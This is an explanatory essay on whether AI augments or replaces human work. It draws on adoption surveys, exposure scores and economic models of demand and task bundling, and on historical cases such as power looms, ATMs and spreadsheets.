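# Does AI augment human work or replace it? The evidence on jobs, tasks and meaningful employment

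## What is the difference between augmenting work and replacing it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help a person do a piece of work, or it can do the work instead. Economists call the first augmentation and the second automation, and study how each affects the number of jobs, pay and the quality of work. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) traces the worry that machines will leave people idle to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine that she feared would impoverish her subjects, and to 1930, when John Maynard Keynes named it "technological unemployment". Today the worry is mainly about office work. The same article cites a warning from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that within five years half of all junior office jobs could be gone and unemployment could be between 10% and 20%. *Building pro-worker artificial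 intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 52% of US workers worried about AI's effect on their jobs. People who already used AI at work were more pessimistic about their prospects than people who did not.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

To judge whether people will lose their jobs because of what AI can do, we need to know what a job consists of. Economists start from the task, which Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, defines as a unit of work activity that produces output. Reading a scan and drafting a letter are both tasks. A skill is a worker's expertise in performing tasks. A job is the position one person holds, and it nearly always bundles several tasks. An occupation, such as radiologist or bookkeeper, is a category of jobs that share a typical bundle of tasks.

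According to Chicago Booth Review, radiologists detect abnormalities in medical images, check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign off on reports. Software that finds tumours more reliably than any doctor takes over the detecting, but somebody still has to do the rest unless other software can do that too. The other tasks may also be hard to separate from detection, because whoever judges the urgency of a shadow on a lung will probably want to look at the shadow. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make this point in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, which describes most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together".

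### Automation, augmentation and replacement

Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Augmentation means a person still does the task, and a machine makes that person faster, better or able to do more. Both terms describe how tasks are done, while replacement means fewer people are employed in a job or occupation because machines do its tasks.

The same event can look like any of the three, depending on the level at which it is described. Suppose a bookkeeper gives a chatbot a pile of receipts and pastes the resulting table into the ledger unchanged. That conversation is automation. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) reports that Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its own chatbot, uses "augmentation" only for those in which "AI collaborates with a user to perform a task". But the larger task of keeping the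 ledger is augmented, because the bookkeeper still checks totals and chases missing receipts, and gets the whole task done faster. The job survives, with less typing. Meanwhile, the occupation may be shrinking, because a firm that used to employ five bookkeepers finds that four can do the work.

A tool can automate a task without replacing the worker, or assist workers and still reduce how many are needed. A claims adjuster might spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week on forms and 30 hours visiting claimants. If software takes over the forms entirely, the adjuster has 40 hours for visits and can make a third more of them. In another case, ten people might answer an insurer's letters. An AI system drafts replies, which they edit and send, and each person gets through a quarter more letters a day. People still handle every letter, but 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8, so if the volume of letters stays the same, the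 insurer needs only eight of them. If the volume rises by a quarter, it still needs all ten, so a description of the tool isn't enough to tell whether jobs will be lost.

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that the distributional effects of a technology depend more on which workers' tasks it automates than on automation as such. The version published by Brookings gives the example of London's taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated this skill, the rarest that taxi drivers had, and augmented other drivers with phones, who could now enter the trade without learning the streets. Taxi drivers' wages fell. In the United States, there were about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people came to drive for Uber. This comparison counts people,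 not hours worked, so it overstates the growth in work if many Uber drivers drive only occasionally.

Acemoglu and colleagues are more worried about the people who lose from that exchange. They imagine AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a trade of 161,000 people in the United States with median pay of $79,000. One, the "Automator", uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each step of a repair. Another, the "Assistant", takes a trained mechanic's photographs, notes and diagnostic data, recommends tests and procedures, and fills in the paperwork. A human does the repair in both cases, but the Automator gives an airline little reason to pay for years of training, while the Assistant is useful only to a trained mechanic. An airline could employ the same number of mechanics with either tool and pay them very differently.

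Acemoglu and colleagues want AI developers to aim for collaboration. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that developers' aims have much effect on the result, since a tool built to imitate an expert may open the expert's field to others. The taxi case supports Agrawal and colleagues on the number of jobs, but it doesn't resolve the worry about the value of training, because the London drivers' training lost its value.

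### What AI does at work, and how many people use it

Most of the recent evidence concerns generative AI, which the survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. ChatGPT is the best-known example. An AI agent is a generative model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work through many steps towards a goal. A chatbot user typically asks questions, reads the answers and corrects them, while someone using an agent can hand over a whole assignment and look at the result, so more tasks could be automated in the strict sense.

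So far, US employees who use AI at work most often use it for writing and research. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 51% of these employees used AI for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 39% for general help with problems. Fewer used it for coding (16%) or automating processes (16%).

Estimates of how many people use AI depend on who is surveyed and what counts as use. Bick and colleagues question about 5,000 US adults each quarter in the Real-Time Population Survey, and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives that survey's estimate of hours. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees and separates daily from occasional users. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers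 businesses, as does *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which also gives a figure that weights each firm by its number of employees.

| What the figure counts (United States) | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | May 2026 | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
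| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% | Gallup |
| Employees who use it daily | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Firms that use AI | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | Census Bureau |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |

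These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The unweighted share of firms using AI is lower because it counts a bakery with three staff the same as a bank with fifty thousand, and some workers use a chatbot even though their employer hasn't adopted AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares adoption by about 18% of firms with use by about 41% of workers at the end of 2025. A survey of executives in the same comparison led to an estimated 78% of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI, according to TechInformed. The estimates also differ partly because the surveys word their questions differently and vary in how minor a use they count.

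Use of generative AI at work is growing quickly. In August 2024, 33% of US workers used it for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the same survey. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 12% of workers in Europe used it in 2024, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Most of those interviews took place in the first half of that year, so the figures are surely out of date.

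Bick and colleagues call the American pattern "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but no more than 70% of the people who do any given task use AI for it. Use ranges from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. According to Nordqvist, the time users report saving equals 2.2% of all work hours. If employers cut jobs to match all the hours saved, the loss would be noticeable but small. That is a rough upper limit for only one way AI can replace work, because a survey of workers doesn't cover a company whose software answers customers with no worker involved. The savings could also be much larger in a few occupations than the average suggests.

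Employers' own answers mostly fit this picture. In the Census data that Bonney and colleagues analyse, 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks, and only 2% of firms reported AI-related cuts in employment. Yet firms that had put AI into more of their business functions, or had invested more in it, were more likely to report cuts. This correlation doesn't show that AI caused the cuts, but it does suggest that when firms say they only augment work, they are describing tasks, and that changes in headcount need to be measured separately.

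### Exposure scores

Researchers first tried to work out which occupations AI could affect, because actual use took time to measure. They produced exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) built one of the best-known sets in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started with O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists what people in each occupation do. The version they used covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For example, acute care nurses set up and monitor equipment such as ventilators, and online merchants e-mail customers to confirm transactions.

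Human raters and the language model GPT-4 then sorted these activities by a single test: could AI cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality? If a chatbot alone could do that, the task went into category E1. If it would take additional software built on top of the model, the task went into E2. Everything else was E0, no exposure. With E1 and E2 standing for the shares of an occupation's tasks in each category, the paper defines three scores:

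- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

So an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them in E1 and three in E2, scores 0.2 on α, 0.35 on β and 0.5 on ζ. (Eloundou and colleagues give tasks O*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of other tasks in most of their calculations.) They estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed on the β measure, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

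The 19% figure measures exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues define "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so it is not the share of jobs at risk. A task that takes half as long is exposed whether the worker spends the saved time on something better or the employer cuts staff. The ratings are also rough. On β, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed only about two-thirds of the time, most raters did not work in the occupations they judged, and barbers came out with fairly high exposure because the method ignores how much each task matters to the job. Since the raters had the models of early 2023 in mind, the scores may well understate what later systems can do.

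What AI could do also differs from what people use it for. Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with actual adoption and found that the scores accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations. Exposure predicts that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but the St. Louis Fed puts the actual figure at 16.8%, probably because medical secretaries handle confidential records. Among special education teachers, 70.9% use AI, about twice the share that common scores predict.

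Even a perfect forecast of AI use would not show how much more of a product customers will buy once it gets cheaper, or whether the remaining tasks will still need a person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts US occupations into four groups, but TechInformed reports that the bureau warns against reading them as forecasts of employment or worker replacement. In its employment forecasts, the bureau expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7%, compared with nearly 4% for all occupations, even though Bick and colleagues find some of the heaviest use of AI in computing.

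### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers use different methods to measure AI's actual, rather than potential, effects on work, depending on the level they are studying. In a randomised trial, they choose by lottery which workers get an AI tool and compare them with the rest. This gives the cleanest measure of the tool's effect on a task but cannot show what happens to a whole occupation. In a before-and-after comparison, they check whether employment or pay changed more in heavily exposed groups than in lightly exposed ones after generative AI arrived, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. In a survey, they ask workers or employers directly, which relies on people's memory and candour but covers things that payroll records don't, such as whether people find their work meaningful.

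## When does automating part of a job lead to fewer jobs?

In May 2026 Amodei, sounding more hopeful than in his earlier warnings, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He expected the remaining work to grow until it filled the day. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans raises another possibility, that lawyers whose work is 90% automated might have less to do and clients would need fewer of them. The outcome depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, and on how the remaining tasks relate to the automated ones.

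### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Most economists start from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. When machines improve, they take over some tasks, and labour's share of the income from production shrinks (the displacement effect). But the machines also make output cheaper, so people can afford more, which raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Innovation can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, and these give labour back some of its lost share.

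The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by workers' share of that output. Suppose an hour of work yields $100 of output and workers get 60% of it, or $60. If automation cuts their share to 54%, the wage falls to $56.70 if output per hour rises by 5%, but rises to $64.80 if output per hour rises by 20%. New tasks that restored the share to 60% would lift the wage to $63 even with the 5% gain in output. Automation therefore hurts workers most when a machine is only just good enough to replace them, because it displaces as many people as a much better machine would but barely lowers the cost of output. Where contracts or minimum wages keep pay from falling, employers may cut jobs instead.

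The model describes a whole economy, in which people who lose their tasks in one occupation can move to another. We need to know about an occupation's customers to tell whether it will shrink.

### How much more customers buy

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI halves the time workers need for tasks that fill 40% of a job. The other 60% takes as long as before, so a unit of output needs 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.8 of the former labour. If labour is the only cost and competition forces prices down in step, the price also falls to 0.8 of its former level. With a constant demand elasticity of ε, customers then buy 0.8^(−ε) times as much as before. Employment is the labour in each unit multiplied by the number of units:

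employment = 0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε)

If AI does the same tasks entirely and at no cost, each unit of output needs 0.6 of the former labour, so 0.6 replaces 0.8 in the formula.

| Demand elasticity | Change in sales when AI halves the time | Change in employment when AI halves the time | Change in employment when AI takes the tasks over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −20% | −40% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −23% |
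| 1 | +25% | none | none |
| 2 | +56% | +25% | +67% |

In this example, the direction of the effect is the same whether AI assists with the tasks or takes them over. Taking them over increases the loss where demand is weak and the gain where demand is strong.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a starker case. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then become able to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm fires nine of the workers. If sales grow more than tenfold, it hires. Amodei's remark about the last 10% depends on the same condition, because everyone can stay employed doing a tenth of the old job only if customers buy ten times as much. People might well want ten times as much software as they can afford now, but they're unlikely to want ten times as many tax returns.

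The break-even elasticity of 1 depends on labour being the only cost. If wages are half of costs and rent and materials are the rest, a 20% saving in labour cuts the price by only 10%. At an elasticity of 2, employment then becomes 0.8 × 0.9^(−2), or about 0.99, of its original level, which is a 1% loss instead of the 25% gain when labour is the only cost. The elasticity would have to be about 2.1 to keep every job. Paying for the AI system has a similar effect, since it uses up part of the saving.

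Firms that face little competition might also keep the gain as profit. If they don't change their prices, sales stay the same, and employment falls by 20% whatever the elasticity. If they pass on half of the saving, the price falls by 10%, and the break-even elasticity is again about 2.1. Spending or investing the profit may create jobs, but probably not many in the same occupation.

The formula also assumes that wages stay fixed, but an occupation can rarely grow by a quarter without raising pay, which pushes prices back up. It ignores quality too, and Gans notes that a better service may attract people who used to go without it. The assumption of constant elasticity is perhaps the most doubtful. As most products get cheaper, people eventually stop wanting more of them, so the same technology could add jobs to an occupation for years and then start to remove them. A single employer's experience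 can't show whether an occupation is growing, because a firm that cuts its prices first wins customers from its rivals and may be hiring while the occupation shrinks.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on jobs and pay depends on whether the automated 40% of tasks are the hard ones or the easy ones. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain, so the hardest of these determines who can enter. If machines take over the hardest tasks, more people qualify and pay falls, as with London's taxi drivers. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is more demanding on average, and pay rises while fewer people can do the job.

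They illustrate this with two groups of US clerks who lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mainly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as flagging items priced below the government's support price, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Over the same period, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. An exposure score would have put both groups in the same category.

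To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson measured how expert each task is from the wording of its official description, on the theory that rare words found mostly in one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, are a sign of specialised knowledge. They then compared the task lists of 1977 and 2018, using software that recognises similar meanings in different words, to see which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. Across 303 occupations, losing expert tasks went with lower pay and higher employment relative to the rest of the economy, and losing inexpert tasks went with the opposite. Separately from expertise, occupations grew when their total number of tasks rose and shrank when it fell.

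These are correlations over four decades in which much else changed, but one test is harder to dismiss because it used only the 1977 lists, which later events can't have influenced. Autor and Thompson calculated from those lists how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, and the results predicted later changes in pay and employment.

The explanation for the falling headcounts is less certain. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, which rules out job losses from saturated demand. They acknowledge in a footnote that saturation could plausibly explain the decline in accounting clerks instead. The rise in pay suggests that qualified people became scarce, but average pay would also rise if firms had dismissed their least skilled clerks.

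### When every step has to be good

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) is about jobs where one badly done task spoils the rest. The name comes from a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such jobs, the value of doing one task well depends on how well people or machines do the others.

Imas sets out the model as follows. A worker has h hours and divides them equally among n tasks. The quality of each task is a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity, and output is the qualities multiplied together:

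output before = (a × h/n)^n

The firm then automates k of the tasks with a machine that does each at quality θ. The worker has the same hours for fewer tasks:

output after = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

In a simple example, a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks, with a quality of 1 on every task. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If a machine of the same quality takes over one task, the worker can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three. Quality on those tasks rises in proportion to the time spent, to 4/3, and output rises to (4/3)^3, or about 2.4. Because the worker does the remaining tasks better, output would fall below its original level only if the machine's quality were below about 0.42.

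Automating a task can therefore make the person who used to do it more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses in occupations of this kind, because the scores add up tasks as if they were independent. They also expect firms to adopt AI for several tasks at once, since automating one task changes the return to automating the next. The gain in the example is surely too large, however, because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time without limit, when a lawyer who spends twice as long on a contract doesn't write one that is twice as good.

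Workers can become more valuable and still lose their jobs. If each lawyer produces 2.4 times as much work but clients want only twice as much, firms will need fewer lawyers, as in Imas's calculator factory. The O-ring model gives a reason to expect higher pay for those who stay, but the number who stay depends on demand.

### Whether the task comes apart from the job

The models assume that the clerks' and lawyers' remaining tasks stay together in one job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask when that assumption holds. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. If separating the tasks costs little, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over one task and leaves a narrower job. Employment then falls if demand for the product is inelastic enough. If separating them is expensive,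 the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work of a person who still does the whole job.

In *The task is not the job*, a Silicon Continent essay for general readers, Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle of tasks might be strong. First, nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A Chinese customer-service firm has used a specialised AI model for two years and still needs human agents, because a routine call can turn delicate, and a manager there said that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. Second, doing one task can make a person better at the next, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. Third, when AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it can be hard to tell which caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want someone accountable for all of it.

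Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could search for flights and book hotels online without them. Employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remained moved to expensive, personalised trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Silicon Continent applies the same reasoning to accountants and bookkeeping clerks. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, but the United States still has 1.6 million of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. Garicano attributes the difference to the fact that accountants apply tax law to particular clients and carry legal responsibility for audits,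 while clerks' ledger entries are easy to split off.

Garicano attributes the decline in the number of these clerks to the job's tasks having been split up, but Autor and Thompson attribute it to the remaining work having become too hard for many people. Both explanations also fit travel agents, whose numbers fell and whose relative pay rose after they lost the simpler part of the job. Figures on pay and headcount can't distinguish between the two explanations. Vacancy records would help, because employers short of qualified clerks would advertise jobs they couldn't fill.

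The strength of a bundle can also change, partly because firms choose where one job ends and another begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this choice as a trade-off. A broad job requires a worker with all the necessary skills, whose pay reflects the hardest task even while they do the easy ones. Narrow jobs avoid this, but workers must spend time handing work over to each other. AI that reduces the skill needed for a task can weaken the reason for keeping it in a broader job. *Workflows and Automation* adds that workers may keep doing tasks a machine could do because the practice makes them better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then changes output very little, while automating the rest changes it more.

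There is little direct evidence on this so far. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that empirical work on how AI reshapes bundles of tasks within real projects is limited. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a Markus' Academy summary of his talk, gives workers in strong bundles a reason to be cautious. If the cost of coordinating people and AI falls, AI will take more of the tasks, leaving only "shells of jobs". More people could do these, so pay would collapse.

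### When AI can do every task

All these theories leave some work for people. If AI can do every task in a job more cheaply than a person, the formula for employment no longer helps. With an elasticity of 2 and 1% of the labour left in each unit, it predicts a hundred times as many jobs as before, yet removing the last 1% leaves none. The hundredfold growth is implausible even in theory, because it requires the price to fall by 99%. If labour was originally half the cost and the other half stays the same, the price can't fall by much more than 50%, so sales roughly quadruple and employment drops to about 4% of its former level. As AI comes close to doing a whole job, then, even strong demand is unlikely to save most of the positions.

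In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers displaced from one occupation move to tasks that machines can't yet do, and their wages depend on whether productivity and new tasks keep up with displacement. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) extends this kind of model to machines that improve as they gather data. Where tasks are poor substitutes for each other, the economy moves towards full automation, but slowly, because each halving of labour's share of tasks takes longer than the last. The productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel exactly, so the paper predicts that wages will stop growing even while output grows explosively. Where tasks substitute for each other more easily, automation can stop before it covers every task, and wages keep rising.

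Autor and Thompson assume that no occupation is ever fully automated, because each keeps some generic tasks that require no training and that machines never take over. In their model, when an occupation loses the last of its expert tasks, employment at first rises, because anyone can now do the job, and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. The occupation then slowly shrinks as workers leave for occupations that lost their expert tasks more recently and are more productive. This may describe inventory clerks fairly well, but the model doesn't cover jobs in which AI and robots can do the generic tasks too.

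In the O-ring model, a worker's value can keep rising until nearly all of the job is automated. When only one task is left, the firm depends entirely on the worker for it, but also has the most to gain from automating it. Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker still does 19 other tasks, the firm spends that money and must keep paying the worker, whereas automating the last task for the same amount saves the whole wage. A reader's comment under the essay concludes that such jobs might look increasingly secure and then disappear almost overnight. Gans is less definite, and says that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution and the firm's alternative to it improve together.

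By the same reasoning, jobs with few tasks are the most vulnerable. Imas worries more about the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. A long-haul driver mostly drives, so a truck that reliably drives itself would leave the driver with little to do.

Garicano and his co-authors have the strongest argument for some people keeping their jobs even when AI can do every task, though only part of it applies in that case. Hand-offs cause problems when AI does some of the tasks and a person does the rest, but the job doesn't need to be split if one AI system can do them all. The same system can make the delicate decisions as well as the routine ones, and use what it learned from a patient when it reads their scan. The part of the argument that still applies is about responsibility. Silicon Continent argues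 that organisations need someone to decide what contracts leave open, and that an AI system can't be sued or usefully fired. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain this standing, but points out that the institutions that hold managers to account took centuries to build.

A rule that only a qualified accountant may sign an audit would keep a person in charge, but one accountant might sign for work that used to occupy a whole office. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. The rule could therefore save the accountant's job without protecting the jobs of the juniors who prepared the figures.

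## Which occupations survived automation in the past?

In 1802, an American cotton weaver worked a single handloom. By 1902, a weaver tended seven or eight power looms and made more than 25 times as much cloth an hour, according to Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?* The power loom, which US mills began using in 1814, wove the cloth itself and left people to keep it supplied and deal with broken threads. Part of the gain came from the weavers' own skill, because they learned to spend less time monitoring each loom, as Bessen (2012) found in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*

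The number of weavers grew in the nineteenth century, even though *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) estimates that machines removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) reports that output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. The two productivity estimates differ, since a 98% saving implies a 50-fold gain in output per hour, but consumption grew faster than either. Sales also grew because the United States had about fourteen times as many people in 1900 as in 1800.

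The growth didn't last. US makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In 2025, 13,900 people operated knitting and weaving machines, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*. Imports caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

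### Why jobs in textiles, steel and cars rose and then fell

Employment in steel and car making also grew for decades while output per hour rose quickly, and then employment fell. Steel consumption rose sharply after US firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, as did car sales after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. Steelmakers had more than 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011.

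Bessen attributes the pattern to the uses buyers have for a product. When cloth is expensive, people buy one set of clothes. As it gets cheaper they buy a second set, and eventually curtains. Once they have cloth for nearly everything they want, a further fall in price hardly raises sales, so any further saving of labour reduces employment.

In his model, buyers have many possible uses for cloth, each with its own value, and they buy cloth for every use that is worth more than the price. If competition keeps prices in line with labour costs and wages stay fixed, the price p also measures the labour in a yard. Employment is then proportional to

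p × D(p)

where D(p) is the share of possible uses worth more than p. Bessen proves that several common distributions of these values produce a rise and then a fall in employment. The simplest is the exponential, D(p) = e^(−p), for which the demand elasticity equals the price. Each row of this example halves the labour in a yard of cloth:

| Price, and demand elasticity | Share of possible uses met | Employment, as a share of its peak |
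|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 53% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 30% |

In the table, the same improvement in technology adds jobs the first two times it occurs and removes them the next three. Faster progress would only move the industry through these stages sooner, so whether it creates or destroys jobs depends on the stage at which the industry starts.

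Using a slightly different distribution and figures for consumption per person, Bessen estimates that demand elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. His curves fit the data very closely, but a smooth curve will fit most slow trends, so the close fit is weak evidence. A better argument for his account is that rival explanations cover only half of the pattern. One is that manufacturing loses workers because its productivity grows faster than other sectors'. Yet in the nineteenth century output per hour grew faster in cotton mills than on grain farms, and the mills were the ones hiring. Another is that people spend a shrinking share of their income on necessities as they get richer, which doesn't explain why demand for cloth soared while nineteenth-century incomes were rising.

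### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over the handling of cash, the core of a bank teller's job. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). Teller jobs grew by about 5% in those 17 years, while total US employment grew by roughly a quarter, so tellers were already becoming a smaller share of the workforce.

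Bessen argues that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, which offset the loss of tellers in each. In Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), the economist Timothy Taylor notes that many states relaxed their limits on opening branches during the 1980s and 1990s, so banks might have expanded even without the machines. He also says that tellers' work shifted from taking cheques and handing out cash to helping customers with a variety of financial problems.

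Teller employment had begun to fall by 2016, though Bessen's paper that year still described it as growing by 2% a year since 2000, and many retellings leave out the decline. The University of Michigan's Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine* puts the number of tellers at about 600,000 in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects 294,500 by 2035. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30%, which implies just under 490,000 tellers in 2010. The occupation has therefore lost between 30% and 43% of its jobs, depending on the count. Advertised vacancies have fallen by almost two-thirds.

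The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline mainly to branch closures, as customers deposit cheques with their phones and visit less often. It also expects video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in the remaining branches. Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* quotes at length an essay by the writer David Oks, who draws a general lesson from the decline. The cash machine automated tasks within branch banking, while the smartphone made the branch itself unnecessary, and Oks thinks only the second kind of change displaces workers on a large scale. As evidence he cites Bank of America, which cut its staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. Those figures cover all employees and the years after a financial crisis, so they don't isolate the effect of phones. Typists also count against his general claim, since they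 lost most of their jobs although offices went on producing documents. But Oks is right about tellers, because cheaper branches could create teller jobs only while customers wanted to visit branches.

### Bookkeepers and accountants

VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, could do in seconds what used to take a person a whole day. Allen Sneider, an accountant and the program's first registered owner, said in an NPR report carried by WFAE (2015) that this speed led clients to ask "what if" questions, such as what would happen to their profits if they hired more people.

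The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* reports that NPR's *Planet Money* counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants in the United States than in 1980, the first full year that the spreadsheet program VisiCalc was on sale. Spreadsheets probably explain the clerks' losses better than the accountants' gains. Total US employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, so accountants would have gained many jobs just by growing at the same rate.

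Bookkeeping clerks have survived in large numbers, but their mix of tasks has changed. They held 1,532,400 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. (Autor and Thompson's lower figure for 2018 evidently reflects a different counting method.) Software now does much of the data entry. The bureau expects the number of clerks to keep falling, and expects clerks to spend more time analysing clients' books and suggesting savings.

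The number of accountants recently fell by 340,000 in five years, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*. Employers complain that they can't find enough accountants, and the number of candidates for the profession's licensing exam is the lowest since 2006, so it seems more likely that people are avoiding the work than that machines are replacing them. Software may be part of why they avoid it. *Technological Investment and Accounting*, by Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, links corporate investment in software to weaker growth in jobs and pay for accounting graduates than for other business graduates, especially those in finance. As the pay gap widened, fewer students chose accounting.

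### Typists and secretaries

The typewriter created far more office jobs than it removed, because it needed an operator. A trained typist could reach 100 words a minute, compared with about 30 by hand, and businesses began to keep records of things they had never written down before. Typists and secretaries rose from less than 0.5% of US employment in 1900 to 3% in 1950, as the economist David Deming writes in *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* (Forked Lightning). Leon (1982) lists secretaries among the 20 occupations that accounted for almost half of the 15.6 million jobs the US added between 1972 and 1980.

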